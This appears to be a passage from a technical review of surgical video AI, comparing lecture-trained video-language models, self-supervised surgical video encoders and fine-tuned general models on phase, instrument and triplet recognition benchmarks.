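*Procedure-Aware Surgical Video-language Pretraining with Hierarchical Knowledge Augmentation* (Yuan, Srivastav and colleagues, 2024) introduces PeskaVLP, a model trained on the same lectures with richer texts added. A language model lists the likely steps of each operation, and the researchers match these to the transcribed speech, which corrects some transcription errors. The language model also expands short step names into descriptions of the instruments and anatomy involved, and shortens the summaries. PeskaVLP is also trained on images alone, to produce similar embeddings for two distorted copies of the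 same clip.

The last addition makes the model sensitive to the order of steps. Suppose two frames show a surgeon dissecting the cystic duct, the next two show the surgeon clipping it, and the text lists the steps in that order. The model computes a mismatch score for each pairing of a frame with a step. An algorithm called dynamic time warping then finds the alignment with the lowest total mismatch that never goes back to an earlier step.

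If the model gives each frame an 80% probability of belonging to the right step, matching a frame to the right step adds 0.22 to the alignment distance, and matching it to the wrong step adds 1.61 (the negative logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2). The lowest total distance for the true order is about 0.9. With the steps reversed, at least three frames must match the wrong step, and the lowest total rises to about 5.1. The loss penalises the model when the total for the true order isn't clearly lower than the total for the reversed order.

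PeskaVLP's paper gives zero-shot phase scores for all these models on the same tests. Each cell shows accuracy and then macro F1, in percent.

| Test | CLIP | SurgVLP | HecVL | PeskaVLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder (Cholec80) | 30.8 / 13.1 | 34.7 / 24.4 | 41.7 / 26.3 | 45.1 / 34.2 |
| Hysterectomy (AutoLaparo) | 17.4 / 9.1 | 21.3 / 16.6 | 23.3 / 18.9 | 26.5 / 23.6 |
| Gastric bypass, Strasbourg | 16.9 / 5.5 | 10.8 / 6.9 | 26.9 / 18.3 | 46.7 / 28.6 |
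| Gastric bypass, Bern | 14.8 / 4.1 | 11.4 / 7.2 | 22.8 / 13.6 | 45.7 / 22.6 |

For gallbladder removal, the F1 scores are better evidence than the accuracies that these models learned something about surgery from the lectures. Calot triangle dissection takes up roughly 39% of the average Cholec80 operation, so a baseline that always predicted this phase would be more accurate than SurgVLP and nearly as accurate as HecVL. Its macro F1 would be only about 8%, because it would score zero on the other six phases.

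PeskaVLP's accuracy was lowest on hysterectomy, probably partly because the WebSurg lectures came from five fields of surgery that did not include gynaecology. The loss for the order of steps lowered F1 on hysterectomy from 24.5 to 23.6, but raised it on gallbladder removal from 30.3 to 34.2. Yuan and colleagues suggest that hysterectomies may follow a less fixed routine.

Most of the models had a lower F1 on gastric bypasses from Bern than on those from Strasbourg. The HecVL paper attributes this to the sentences that describe the phases, which follow the Strasbourg procedure, while Bern surgeons often skip some of its steps. A new hospital may therefore need to write its own sentences, though this is far less work than labelling its videos.

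The text descriptions of surgical phases need careful wording. PeskaVLP's published list for gastric bypass uses the same sentence for closing a gap behind the bowel and for joining two pieces of small bowel, so a model using that list can't tell these phases apart. The researchers also leave out the dataset's twelfth phase, "other", because its definition is ambiguous. Later work such as *A Hierarchy-Aware Video-Language Model Evaluation and Hyperbolic Baseline for Surgery* (2026) does the same to keep scores comparable. A system running during an operation would have to handle those frames too.

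### Lectures need general pretraining underneath

The lecture collection is tiny compared with the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. To test whether the lectures alone were enough to train a model, Yuan and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on them from random weights in the PeskaVLP paper. Its accuracy averaged 14.0% over the four tests in the table above, lower than the 19.9% CLIP got without any surgical training. Starting from CLIP's weights and training on the lectures gave 21.6%.

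SurgVLP's image network starts from ImageNet weights, which gave an F1 of 24.4 on phases of gallbladder surgery, against 19.6 from CLIP's weights and 10.4 from random ones. The network seems to learn surgical words and scenes from the lectures, building on an existing ability to process images.

The speech may not improve the image network itself much. In a test that froze each network and trained only a small output layer on labelled Cholec80 frames, SurgVLP reached 63.5% accuracy and the plain ImageNet network 66.4%. A network that had learned from the lecture frames without the words reached 68.2%. PeskaVLP did best, with 69.9%, but it also learns from images without words. The speech therefore mainly taught SurgVLP to link pictures with words, which makes zero-shot use possible.

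### How lectures differ from live operations

Lecturers edit their videos, so their words may not match what is on screen. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who talks about the importance of careful dissection after cutting that step out of the video or showing it much earlier. A lecturer may also recall bleeding in another patient while the screen shows an operation that is going well. In both cases the model learns to match a sentence with the wrong footage.

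The speech is also out of sync with the video, because lecturers often describe an action before it appears. This is one reason for using short clips. In tests on SurgVLP, four-second clips scored 24.1 on phase recognition (mean average precision) and ten-second clips scored 17.3. Longer clips include more frames unrelated to the spoken sentence. Varying the length between two and ten seconds worked best, scoring 26.7.

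Lecturers rarely mention what their audience can already see, such as scissors and irrigators (tubes that rinse the area). SurgVLP's scores for these two instruments, 7.8 and 7.9, were among its lowest. Both are also rare in the test videos, which lowers average precision for any weak model, so the lack of narration is probably only part of the reason.

Lecturers might naturally cut complications as well, but how often they do so is unclear. If they cut most of them, lecture-trained models would have few examples of the events for which a warning would be most useful. A model in the operating room also has to label the long stretches of a live operation that lectures would leave out.

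### Eye surgery

Eye surgeons operate through a microscope, so their videos look very different from those filmed inside the abdomen. For *OphCLIP*, Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built a separate collection from YouTube with 375,198 pairs of video clips and text, about 15 times as many as SurgVLP had. It includes 13,654 narrated videos and 30,636 silent ones. A language model rewrote the narration to focus on details such as instruments, drugs and the purpose of a step.

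To learn from silent videos, OphCLIP takes a narrated video, finds a silent one with a similar title and treats the two as a matching pair.

On Cataract-1K, a set of cataract operations, OphCLIP recognised phases with 62.8% accuracy without any labels. CLIP got 6.9%, and a version of CLIP trained on the same eye videos got 20.8%. Most of the improvement came from OphCLIP's training method. The silent videos added one to seven points, depending on the wording of the phases.

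OphCLIP did worse on finer distinctions. On OphNet, another eye surgery dataset, its accuracy was 18.2% with 96 phases to choose from and 7.1% with 232 smaller operations. It identified instruments in Cataract-1K with a mean average precision of 21.2, against 13.9 for CLIP, which reported every instrument in every frame. OphCLIP still gave false alarms 45% of the time.

Most of the test videos show cataract surgery, so we can infer little from the results about glaucoma or corneal surgery. Hu and colleagues add that YouTube videos introduce regional habits and inconsistent terminology.

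### Progress since 2024

The scores of SurgVLP, HecVL and PeskaVLP are now mostly of historical interest because newer models learn from much larger lecture collections. *SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) reports that SurgLaVi-β, the smaller version of one such collection, SurgLaVi, has 112,700 clip-text pairs. *SurgAtlas* has 793,200, including questions and answers.

*SurgNarrator* (Feng, Ma et al., 2026) compares older and newer models on the same tests, without training them further on those tests. One of them, SurgCLIP-β, was trained on SurgLaVi-β. The paper's own model, also called SurgNarrator, was trained on 87% of the same videos but started from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a general model that turns images and text into embeddings.

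| Test | SurgVLP | PeskaVLP | SurgCLIP-β | SurgNarrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder phases, F1 | 32.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 48.7 |
| Hysterectomy phases, F1 | 7.2 | 28.4 | 46.0 | 52.5 |
| Prostate removal phases, F1 | 6.1 | 9.9 | 28.0 | 32.1 |
| Gastric bypass phases, Strasbourg, F1 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 26.1 | 28.6 |
| Gastric bypass phases, Bern, F1 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| Gallbladder instruments, mAP | 31.2 | 38.9 | 36.8 | 44.9 |
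| Gallbladder triplets, mAP | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

The largest gains were on hysterectomy and prostate removal. There was no gain on the Bern gastric bypasses, which Feng and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in training data. Recognising triplets remains very hard. SurgNarrator had the best score in the comparison, 5.7, while the specialist model in the SurgVLP paper scored 30.8 on a slightly different version of the dataset.

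Part of SurgNarrator's improvement comes from choosing better wrong answers for the model to reject during training. Neighbouring clips in a video often look almost the same but show different steps, so Feng and colleagues include the neighbours' sentences among these wrong answers. They leave out any sentence too close in meaning to the right one, because two clips may show the same thing. Together these changes added 4.5 points to average accuracy on phases, steps and actions.

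These scores differ from those in the original papers. PeskaVLP's accuracy on the Strasbourg bypasses was 46.7% in its own paper and 29.4% here. One difference in method is that Feng and colleagues represent each moment by 16 frames centred on it, while the PeskaVLP test used single frames. A live system would have to wait for the frames that come after the moment.

Better training methods help even when the lecture videos stay the same. *HyperVLP* (2026) uses the same videos and type of network as HecVL and PeskaVLP, but recognises phases consistently better. It places the embeddings in a curved (hyperbolic) space, which suits the way phases branch into steps. Older models can also help train new ones. The ZEN encoder, described in *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures*, learned partly by imitating PeskaVLP, so it can also match frames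 with sentences.

PeskaVLP labels each frame separately, so its predictions can jump between phases from one second to the next. *Large-Small Model Collaboration for Zero-Shot Surgical Phase Recognition* (2026) uses these predictions as rough labels to train a small model that learns how phases follow one another. The method keeps only the predictions that seem reliable and repeats the process. Its accuracy was 25% to 43% higher than PeskaVLP's, and it also beat an output layer trained on labels for all the training videos. It needs no manual labels, but it requires further training on video from the new setting. Other researchers have adapted these models using a few labelled examples, or have adapted them to judge the critical view of safety.

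### Questions about what the surgeon is doing and why

A model that only matches video frames with sentences can't explain why a surgeon is retracting the liver. Lecturers often give the reasons for such actions, and SUREON uses their explanations to write questions for models that answer in text. Most of its authors work at Intuitive, which makes surgical robots.

Perez and colleagues observe that lecturers mostly talk about important events and safety and don't describe everything in view, so they use only the moments when a surgeon explicitly links a remark to something visible. Language models turn each of these moments into a question with a correct answer. For most questions, other language models write wrong options in the style of the correct one.

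Many such questions are easy to guess without the video because some answers are more common in surgery. The researchers gave the questions to several models without the video and discarded those that the models consistently got right. This left 76,061 training questions covering 168 kinds of operation. Six surgeons checked a separate test set of 340 questions.

On the test set, surgeons answered 64.9% of questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 52.2%, GPT-5.1 got 46.8%, and random guessing would get 14.6%. SUREON-VLM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the researchers' questions and labelled public datasets, got 48.2%. With only 340 questions, the differences between the three models aren't statistically significant, but the surgeons clearly did better than all of them.

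The surgeons scored 96.5% on describing an action in general terms but only 35.1% on explaining its purpose, so the answers marked correct for purpose questions may depend on details the lecturer knew but the video doesn't show. Gemini scored 31.8% without any video, about twice what guessing would give, so the filtering didn't remove every clue.

The same model scored 20.7% when trained only on 5.5 million questions from labelled public datasets, about things like instruments and phases, and 44.1% when trained only on the 76,061 questions from lectures. The lecture questions have an advantage because the test questions come from the same process and have a similar style. Still, the large gap suggests that lectures contain knowledge about the reasons for surgical actions that ordinary labels leave out.

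## Does pretraining on unlabelled surgical video help once labels are available?

Surgical video encoders learn from images alone, so unlike lecture-trained models they can use the majority of surgical video, which has no narration. Training them further on labels for a particular task usually works better than doing the same with a model pretrained on everyday images or video. The gain is largest for outlining small anatomical structures, for unusual operations and when labels are scarce. With plenty of labels, it is a few points for recognising the phases of common operations and close to zero for assessing the critical view of safety. It also depends on which general model is used for comparison, and one recent general model does better than most of the surgical encoders.

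### Learning without labels

VideoMAE, a general method for video, hides most of a clip and trains a network to rebuild the missing pixels. Yang and colleagues adapted it for SurgVISTA. They take 16 frames spaced four seconds apart, so a clip covers about a minute of surgery, and divide it into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and two frames. If the frames measure 224 × 224 pixels, a clip has 196 positions and eight time steps, or 1,568 blocks. SurgVISTA's training hides the same 85% of positions throughout the clip, which leaves about 235 blocks visible. If it hid different positions in each frame, the network could copy a missing block from a neighbouring frame.

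The loss is the average squared difference between the real and the rebuilt pixels. To lower it, the network has to work out where the edge of the liver continues, or where the hidden half of a grasper is. But the loss also penalises errors on details that nobody could predict, such as the shape of a puff of smoke or a reflection on wet tissue. Wu, Holm and colleagues (2026) argue in *SurgMotion* that trying to predict these details wastes much of the network's capacity.

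V-JEPA, another general method, predicts features instead of pixels. A student network receives only the visible blocks, and a teacher network receives the whole clip. A small predictor then uses the student's output to estimate the teacher's features for the hidden blocks. The basic loss is

L = (1/|M|) Σᵢ |ẑᵢ − zᵢ|

where M is the set of hidden blocks, zᵢ is the teacher's feature list for block i and ẑᵢ is the estimate. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. In SurgMotion, each training step moves them 0.075% of the way towards the student's current weights.

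The features don't have to record the exact shape of the smoke, so the network can leave it out and represent what is predictable, such as an instrument and the tissue it is pulling. However, both networks could bring the loss to zero without learning anything useful by giving the same features for every clip, so Wu and colleagues add a penalty when features vary too little. They also give more weight to hidden areas where the pixels change most, because these often contain a working instrument. Smoke and flowing blood change quickly too, so this weighting can't fully separate them from a moving instrument.

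Distillation trains a student network to copy the features of a teacher network. In DINO, the teacher is again a running average of the student. The two networks receive different crops of the same picture, such as a close view of a clipper and a wide view of the whole scene, and the student must produce the same output as the teacher. This encourages the student to recognise what the picture shows regardless of framing and colour. *Scaling up self-supervised learning for improved surgical foundation models* uses DINO to train SurgeNetXL on single frames.

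*Surg-3M* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends DINO to train its encoder, SurgFM. The student must also match the teacher on neighbouring frames and on similar frames from other patients who had the same operation, which should teach it to ignore small movements and differences in organ colour. These extra matching tasks raised mean average precision for instrument recognition from 92.9 to 94.0 but left the F1 score for phase recognition unchanged at 76.7. The paper also crops out equipment makers' on-screen text so that the encoder learns about tissue and instruments instead of the brand of camera.

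The teacher can also be an already trained model. As SurgVISTA learns to rebuild hidden blocks of video, it also learns to copy the features of EndoSSL, an image encoder trained on 23.3 million private frames of keyhole surgery. Yang and colleagues added the copying because dividing a clip into blocks loses fine detail. It also lets SurgVISTA benefit from far more footage than its own 3.55 million frames. ZEN copies two teachers, PeskaVLP and a large image encoder that ZEN's developers trained on the same frames as ZEN.

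It isn't clear which training signal works best. The ZEN developers compared five methods on the same frames and found that a newer version of DINO did best, ahead of rebuilding hidden parts of single images. *Scaling Video Pretraining for Surgical Foundation Models* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of its SurgRec encoder trained on the same videos. Across four kinds of surgery and examination, the version that rebuilds pixels averaged 43.6% accuracy and the version that predicts features averaged 35.4%. Wu and colleagues got their best results from predicting features, but they used different data and a modified method.

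### The main encoders

| Encoder | Footage for pretraining | What it learns to do | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurgeNetXL | 4.7 million frames, over 23 procedures | Match crops of one frame | 6 datasets, 3 tasks |
| SurgFM | 4,194 videos, 938 hours, 35 procedures | Match crops and similar frames | 6 datasets, 3 tasks |
| SurgVISTA | 3,650 videos, 3.55 million frames, over 20 procedures | Rebuild hidden blocks and copy a teacher | 13 datasets, 6 procedures |
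| ZEN | Over 4,780 videos, 4.3 million frames, over 21 procedures | Copy two teachers | 20 tasks, 9 procedures |
| SurgMotion | 3,658 hours from 50 sources | Predict hidden features | 17 benchmarks |
| SurgRec | 10,535 videos, 214.5 million frames | Rebuild pixels or predict features | 16 datasets |

The amounts of pretraining footage are hard to compare. SurgeNetXL and ZEN use one frame per second, and counting every frame of the same video would give a total about 25 times higher. Much of the footage also comes from YouTube or the same few public datasets.

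### Gains by task

The next table compares some of these encoders with the best general model in the same paper. The scores are percentages, except the skill correlation. SurgeNetXL's developers fine-tuned every model, while Wu and colleagues kept the encoders frozen and trained an added output network.

| Task | Encoder | Best general model | Surgical encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines, gallbladder removal (Dice) | SurgeNetXL | 65 | 70 |
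| Outlines, removal of the oesophagus (Dice) | SurgeNetXL | 63 | 69 |
| Outlines, prostate removal (Dice) | SurgeNetXL | 63 | 66 |
| Phases, gallbladder removal (F1) | SurgMotion | 81.2 | 84.2 |
| Phases, hysterectomy (F1) | SurgeNetXL | 70 | 74 |
| Phases, hysterectomy (F1) | SurgMotion | 74.6 | 78.7 |
| Phases, pituitary surgery (F1) | SurgMotion | 56.9 | 75.5 |
| Triplets, gallbladder removal (mAP) | SurgMotion | 36.9 | 39.5 |
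| Short keyhole actions (accuracy) | SurgMotion | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| Skill, robotic training exercises (rank correlation) | SurgMotion | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Critical view of safety, Endoscapes (mAP) | SurgeNetXL | 47 | 47 |

The Dice score measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the true one, and equals twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. SurgeNet, a smaller version of SurgeNetXL trained on 2.6 million frames, had its largest Dice advantage over an ImageNet network on small or rare structures, such as nerves and the thoracic duct, a thin vessel in the chest. It gained little on instruments or on large organs such as the liver, which networks trained on everyday images already outline fairly well.

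SurgVISTA's results are similar. Yang and colleagues report that it beat the best general video model at recognising hysterectomy phases by 4.7% in accuracy and 7.3% in Jaccard similarity, although hysterectomies made up only about 1% of its pretraining footage. It also led by 5.8% at recognising combinations of instrument, action and target in gallbladder surgery. For assessing the critical view of safety in the Endoscapes dataset, its relative gains were only 0.1% in accuracy and 1.9% in mean average precision.

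ZEN and PeskaVLP scored about the same (38.6 and 38.2) on Cholec80-CVS, another set of labels for the critical view. ZEN's F1 was 33.2, against 29.8 for a network trained on ImageNet, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This task may depend on details that general pretraining on surgical footage doesn't emphasise, such as whether tissue still covers the back of a duct.

Over the 15 tasks with labelled training data, ZEN averaged 0.603 when fully fine-tuned and 0.579 when frozen. The next-best encoder, SurgeNet, averaged 0.550 and 0.536. Frozen ZEN therefore beat the other encoders even when they were fully fine-tuned, so a hospital without much computing power could keep ZEN frozen and train only the output layers. These averages combine different measures, including Dice, F1 and scores for written answers, so they are useful for ranking the encoders but don't show how accurate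 any of them is.

SurgMotion's large gain on pituitary surgery should be treated with some caution, because PitVis, the dataset for this test, is also among the sources of its pretraining footage. The paper lists 121 gallbladder videos from Cholec80 and M2CAI16, which is the total number in the two datasets, including test videos. It also lists all 50 videos of PmLR50, a liver surgery dataset on which SurgMotion's phase F1 was 17 points higher than that of the best general model. The encoder had no labels for these videos, but it may have learned features of the test patients. Yang and colleagues were more careful, keeping the test videos out of pretraining and dropping five Cholec80 test videos that might also be in M2CAI16's training set.

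### Better general models shrink the gain

SurgeNetXL and ZEN were compared only with general networks trained on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues also tested DINOv3, a much newer general image encoder, and the older surgical encoders did quite poorly in comparison.

| Frozen encoder | Training material | Gallbladder phases, F1 | Triplets, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurgMotion | Surgical video | 84.2 | 39.5 |
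| GastroNet | Images from inside the digestive tract | 81.2 | 27.4 |
| DINOv3-L | Everyday images | 81.2 | 36.9 |
| SurgVLP | Narrated surgical lectures | 74.1 | 24.1 |
| SurgeNetXL | Surgical frames | 69.2 | 27.4 |
| EndoViT | Surgical frames | 36.8 | 18.1 |
| GSViT | Surgical video | 8.1 | 3.2 |

Pretraining on surgical video doesn't make up for an outdated training method or a small network. DINOv3 matched or beat every surgical encoder except SurgMotion on both tasks, and GSViT's F1 of 8.1 and accuracy of 39.1% are no better than the majority baseline.

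These rankings also depend on how the models were tested. SurgeNetXL's developers fine-tuned the whole network and found that it beat ImageNet pretraining at recognising surgical phases, whereas Wu and colleagues kept the network frozen. Many of its features may need some adjustment before they are useful. Wu and colleagues also trained 16 output networks for each encoder and reported the best result, which probably raises all the scores a little.

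Part of the gain from pretraining on surgical video may come from training on video of any kind. Yang and colleagues found that general models trained on everyday video beat those trained on everyday images on every surgical phase dataset. The average difference in accuracy was 1.5% on gallbladder removal and 10.8% on Cataract-101, a set of cataract operations. To measure what surgical footage adds, researchers should therefore compare a surgical video encoder with a general video encoder.

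### New operations and new hospitals

Yang and colleagues found that SurgVISTA beat all the general and surgical encoders they tested on each of three cataract datasets, although its pretraining included no eye surgery. On ESD57, a private set of operations to remove early tumours from the lining of the digestive tract, it beat the best general video model by 2.8% in accuracy and 5.4% in Jaccard similarity. On Prostate21, a private set of prostate operations, it beat a general image encoder by 8.0% in triplet recognition. Both private sets came from hospitals whose videos were not in the pretraining data.

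Most of ZEN's pretraining videos show keyhole surgery in the abdomen. Its developers tested it on questions about pituitary surgery, such as which instruments are visible. ZEN scored highest when the encoders were fine-tuned, but its lead over the others was statistically significant only when they were frozen. ZEN also led by 6.9% at recognising triplets of instrument, action and tissue in liver surgery, but those videos came from the developers' own hospital, which had also supplied videos of 100 liver operations for pretraining.

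All of these tests except the liver one involve operations or hospitals that were new to the pretrained encoder, but the researchers then trained it on labelled videos from the new setting. The results suggest that a hospital could adapt an encoder to an unfamiliar operation using its own labels. They provide little evidence on whether a finished phase recogniser would keep working if a hospital installed it without further training.

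### Comparison with specialist models

Most specialist models start from ImageNet, so the comparison with ImageNet above is also a comparison with a simple specialist. Che and colleagues also compared SurgFM with the best earlier models on each dataset. For phases, they report that Jaccard similarity rose by 3.9 points on Cholec80, 4.7 on M2CAI16 and 8.9 on AutoLaparo, the hysterectomy dataset. SurgFM also gained 4.6 points on instruments in Cholec80 and 3.1 on actions in CholecT50. With half of the labelled data, it still beat the earlier models on AutoLaparo and matched them on Cholec80.

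SurgVISTA recognised the phases of gallbladder surgery with 91.5% accuracy and a Jaccard similarity of 78.1%. It used only a single output layer, while the other surgical encoders in that comparison had an extra network to track the order of phases. Its accuracy exceeded that of EndoSSL, the best of the others, by 1.1% on M2CAI16 and 2.2% on AutoLaparo.

A surgical encoder trained with labels can match or beat specialist models, which neither general models nor lecture-trained models did without labels. The improvement is usually a few points on the public benchmarks for common operations. Needing fewer labels may be the larger practical benefit. SurgeNet outlined anatomy in oesophagus surgery better after training on 6 patients than a network pretrained on ImageNet did after training on 27. In prostate surgery, it did better with 20 patients than the ImageNet network did with 84. The difference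 was small on the gallbladder dataset.

### Which videos should go into pretraining?

Alapatt, Murali and colleagues (2023), in *Jumpstarting Surgical Computer Vision*, ran over 300 experiments to find out which footage is worth collecting. They pretrained the same small network, ResNet-50, on 20 collections of unlabelled video with a contrastive method that works on pairs of images and, unlike SurgVLP, uses no sentences. They then fine-tuned each network on labels for phases or for the critical view of safety.

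The effect of pretraining depended heavily on the type of operation. With only three labelled gallbladder videos, pretraining on Cholec80 raised the phase F1 from 50.4 to 61.7. For hysterectomy, pretraining on the same videos lowered the F1 from 50.8 to 47.7 with three labelled videos and from 70.1 to 61.5 with all ten. A more careful comparison used about 50 videos of each of eight procedures, all from Strasbourg. Pretraining on gallbladder videos improved results on the gallbladder tasks with every amount of labels, while pretraining on the other seven procedures helped much less and sometimes gave worse results than ImageNet pretraining.

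The source hospital mattered much less. The researchers compared sets of about 25 gallbladder surgery videos from Strasbourg, from Germany and from four Italian hospitals. Pretraining on each set gave better results than pretraining on ImageNet, and some of the other sets worked better than the one from Strasbourg, where the test videos were recorded. A hospital could therefore benefit from another hospital's unlabelled videos of the same operation.

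The results are more mixed at a larger scale. The table shows F1 for phases and mean average precision for the critical view, with few labelled videos and with all of them.

| Pretraining | Phases, 3 videos | Phases, 40 videos | Critical view, 15 videos | Critical view, 120 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 50.4 | 80.3 | 33.8 | 50.0 |
| 400 gallbladder videos, one hospital | 62.2 | 82.5 | 35.0 | 52.2 |
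| 405 gallbladder videos, five hospitals | 61.1 | 82.2 | 34.2 | 51.4 |
| 420 videos, 45 of gallbladder removal | 58.1 | 79.1 | 34.0 | 53.3 |
| 375 videos, none of gallbladder removal | 55.7 | 80.5 | 31.5 | 54.5 |

Pretraining on gallbladder videos gave the best phase recognition, but its gain over ImageNet pretraining fell from 11.8 points with three labelled videos to 2.2 with all 40. For assessing the critical view of safety with all the labels, the best pretraining set contained no gallbladder videos. Scores with few labels varied by several points depending on which labelled videos the researchers picked.

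A reviewer for the MICCAI 2024 conference, which published the study, pointed out that the large-scale results didn't fully support the earlier finding about matching the operation. Reviewers also objected that the study used only one pretraining method and two kinds of task, and one thought it unrealistic to have just a handful of labelled videos. Alapatt and colleagues replied that they shared the concerns about how far the findings apply and had toned down their claims.

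Later work with more footage favours pretraining on a broad mixture of operations. In the SurgeNetXL experiments, videos of the target operation again beat a mixed collection of similar size for gallbladder and oesophagus surgery. But the full mixed collection of 2.6 million frames did better still, by 8.1% on gallbladder outlines and 0.9% on the oesophagus. Further pretraining on the target operation then added almost nothing.

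Yang and colleagues pretrained SurgVISTA on five video collections of increasing size. The first four included no liver surgery, yet from the first to the fourth, accuracy on liver surgery rose by 3.4% and Jaccard similarity by 10.1%. Each larger collection also contained more kinds of operation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. With a few hundred videos and a small network, it seems best to pretrain on the same operation as the target task, but unrelated operations appear to help too with millions of frames and a larger network.

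Neurosurgery accounts for about 78% of the hours in SurgMotion's footage, so Wu and colleagues choose clips to give each specialty an equal share of the training. Lu and colleagues balance SurgRec by grouping about 554,000 clips by visual similarity and picking typical clips from each group, keeping about 10% overall. This removes many near-duplicates, and the model trains on far fewer frames than the headline figure of 214.5 million.

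With the same amount of computing, training on a balanced collection instead of the unbalanced one raised average accuracy over the four domains from 33.2% to 43.6%. Accuracy rose by 24.6 percentage points on robotic surgery, 14.8 on endoscopy (examinations with a camera inside the body) and 4.4 on cataract surgery. It fell by 2.4 points on keyhole surgery, which had dominated the unbalanced collection.

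These figures conflict with the scores for individual datasets in the same paper, where the balanced model is ahead or level on all 16 datasets, including every keyhole one. The unbalanced model matches or beats general VideoMAE on 14 of those datasets, yet its four-domain average is about five points lower than VideoMAE's. Both sets of results favour balancing, but the size of the benefit and the loss on keyhole surgery are uncertain.

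SurgRec's gain over general pretraining was also uneven. The version that reconstructs pixels beat VideoMAE by 5.4 points on average, while the version that predicts features beat the general JEPA model by 1.9 points and did slightly worse than it on cataract and robotic surgery. Absolute accuracy was low, at about 30% on the phases of gallbladder surgery. Fifteen of the 16 test datasets were also used as pretraining sources, so the benchmark is not a good test of transfer to new hospitals.

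### Adapting a general video model for liver surgery

Training a surgical encoder from scratch takes a lot of computation. SurgVISTA took ten days on eight specialised processors. To use less, Pezold, Kurylec and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging generic foundation models for multimodal surgical data analysis*, started with the published V-JEPA, which had learned from two million videos of mostly everyday activities. They continued its training for 12 hours on unlabelled videos of bowel surgery, gallbladder removal and gastric bypass, then froze the encoder and trained output networks on labels.

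One study used 55 liver surgery videos from the researchers' own hospital to test whether a model could predict which patients would stay longer than the median four days and which would have worse complications than the median. Extra training on unlabelled videos, none of which showed liver surgery, left accuracy on length of stay at 50% and raised it on complications from 59% to 70%. However, the overlap between patients predicted to have worse complications and those who actually had them fell from 19% to 13%.

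Neither model was useful for these predictions. Judging by the length of the test videos, always predicting a shorter stay would be right about 73% of the time, and always predicting no worse than median complications about 83%. Adding heart rate and blood pressure raised the best scores to 63% and 75%, still below these baselines. The test set had only 13 patients, and a video of the operation may not contain much information about how long the patient will stay in hospital.

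The approach worked better for recognising 14 phases of bowel surgery. General V-JEPA with a trained output network reached 62% accuracy, and adapting it with 12 hours of training on unlabelled surgery raised this to 64%. The best entry in a 2017 competition on the same data scored 61%, though its average overlap with the correct phases was slightly higher, at 40% against 38% for the adapted model. So a general video model could match specialist models from 2017.

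## Can a fine-tuned general model match a small specialist?

General multimodal models do far better on surgical tasks after fine-tuning on labelled examples, and can then match a small specialist model. Which performs better depends on the dataset and on the kind of labels each model learns from. The specialist usually costs much less to train and run, so it is the better choice when accuracy is about equal. The most detailed evidence comes from Skobelev and colleagues, who trained several models on the neurosurgical videos they had used to test models without fine-tuning.

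### Training on neurosurgical instruments

The researchers trained on 47,618 frames from 53 operations and tested on 20,016 frames from the other 13. Their general model was Gemma 3 27B, which has 27 billion weights. It scored 9.8% exact match before they fine-tuned it with LoRA.

One version of Gemma output instrument names as text and reached 47.63%. The other replaced the text output with a classification layer and reached 51.08%. This layer averages the model's internal features for a frame and gives a probability for each of the 31 instruments, and any instrument above 50% counts as present. The two runs also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the output type may not explain the whole difference.

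The specialist was YOLOv12-m, the object detector from the public leaderboard. It has 26 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Gemma, and had already learned to draw boxes around objects in everyday photographs. The researchers trained it on boxes around the instruments, then ignored where its boxes were and scored only the instrument names. It reached 54.73%.

| Model | Labels used in training | Exact match | Jaccard similarity |
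|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, no further training | None | 9.8% | 26.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Lists of instruments | 39.6% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, text answers | Lists of instruments | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, classification layer | Lists of instruments | 51.1% | 61.3% |
| YOLOv12-m | Boxes with names | 54.7% | 64.0% |

YOLO led the best version of Gemma by 3.7 points, though with only 13 test operations the lead might not hold elsewhere. The difference in compute was much larger. Training and testing the text version of Gemma took 640 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H200 chips, while YOLO took 91 hours on the less powerful L40S.

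None of these models is close to the lay annotators. Even YOLO got the full list of instruments wrong in 45% of frames.

### Does a larger adapter help?

Skobelev and colleagues also tested whether too few trainable weights limited Gemma's performance. They trained the classification version at ten LoRA ranks, from 2 to 1,024. The adapter has 4.7 million trainable weights at rank 2 and 2.4 billion at rank 1,024, about 90 times as many as YOLO has in total.

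Accuracy on the training frames rose from 35.9% to 98.6%, but accuracy on the 13 new operations peaked at 39.6%, at rank 1,024. With the largest adapter, Gemma had nearly memorised the training frames but had not learned to recognise the same instruments reliably in another patient. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is the difference between operations, not the size of the adapter.

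That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that 40% is a ceiling. Each model in the sweep trained for three epochs (passes through the training data). Training a rank-1,024 model for ten epochs instead raised the score by 11.5 points, to 51.08%, even though accuracy on the training frames was already close to 100% after three.

The smaller adapters may also have needed more training. The rank-2 adapter reached only 35.9% on its own training frames, so it had not learned even those. The learning rate was 0.000005, a twentieth of the rate in two other surgical LoRA studies described below, which used ranks of 8 and 16. A small adapter with a higher learning rate or more epochs might have done about as well as the largest one, with much less compute.

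### Rare instruments explain only part of the errors

The researchers split the data by operation, as a fair test requires. But some instruments appear in only a few operations, so the training and test frames contained very different numbers of them.

| Instrument | Training frames | Test frames | Test frames where Gemma found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suction microdebrider (a rotating cutter with suction) | 94 | 497 | 0 |
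| Aspirating dissector | 88 | 2,319 | 0 |
| Backbiting rongeur (a bone punch) | 144 | 1,041 | 20 |
| Surgical knife | 1,364 | 1,422 | 69 |
| Grasper | 6,812 | 509 | 10 |
| Drill | 1,639 | 2,116 | 1,672 |

The last column is for the version with the classification layer. The 94 microdebrider frames may come from only one or two operations, so they contain less information than 94 independent frames would.

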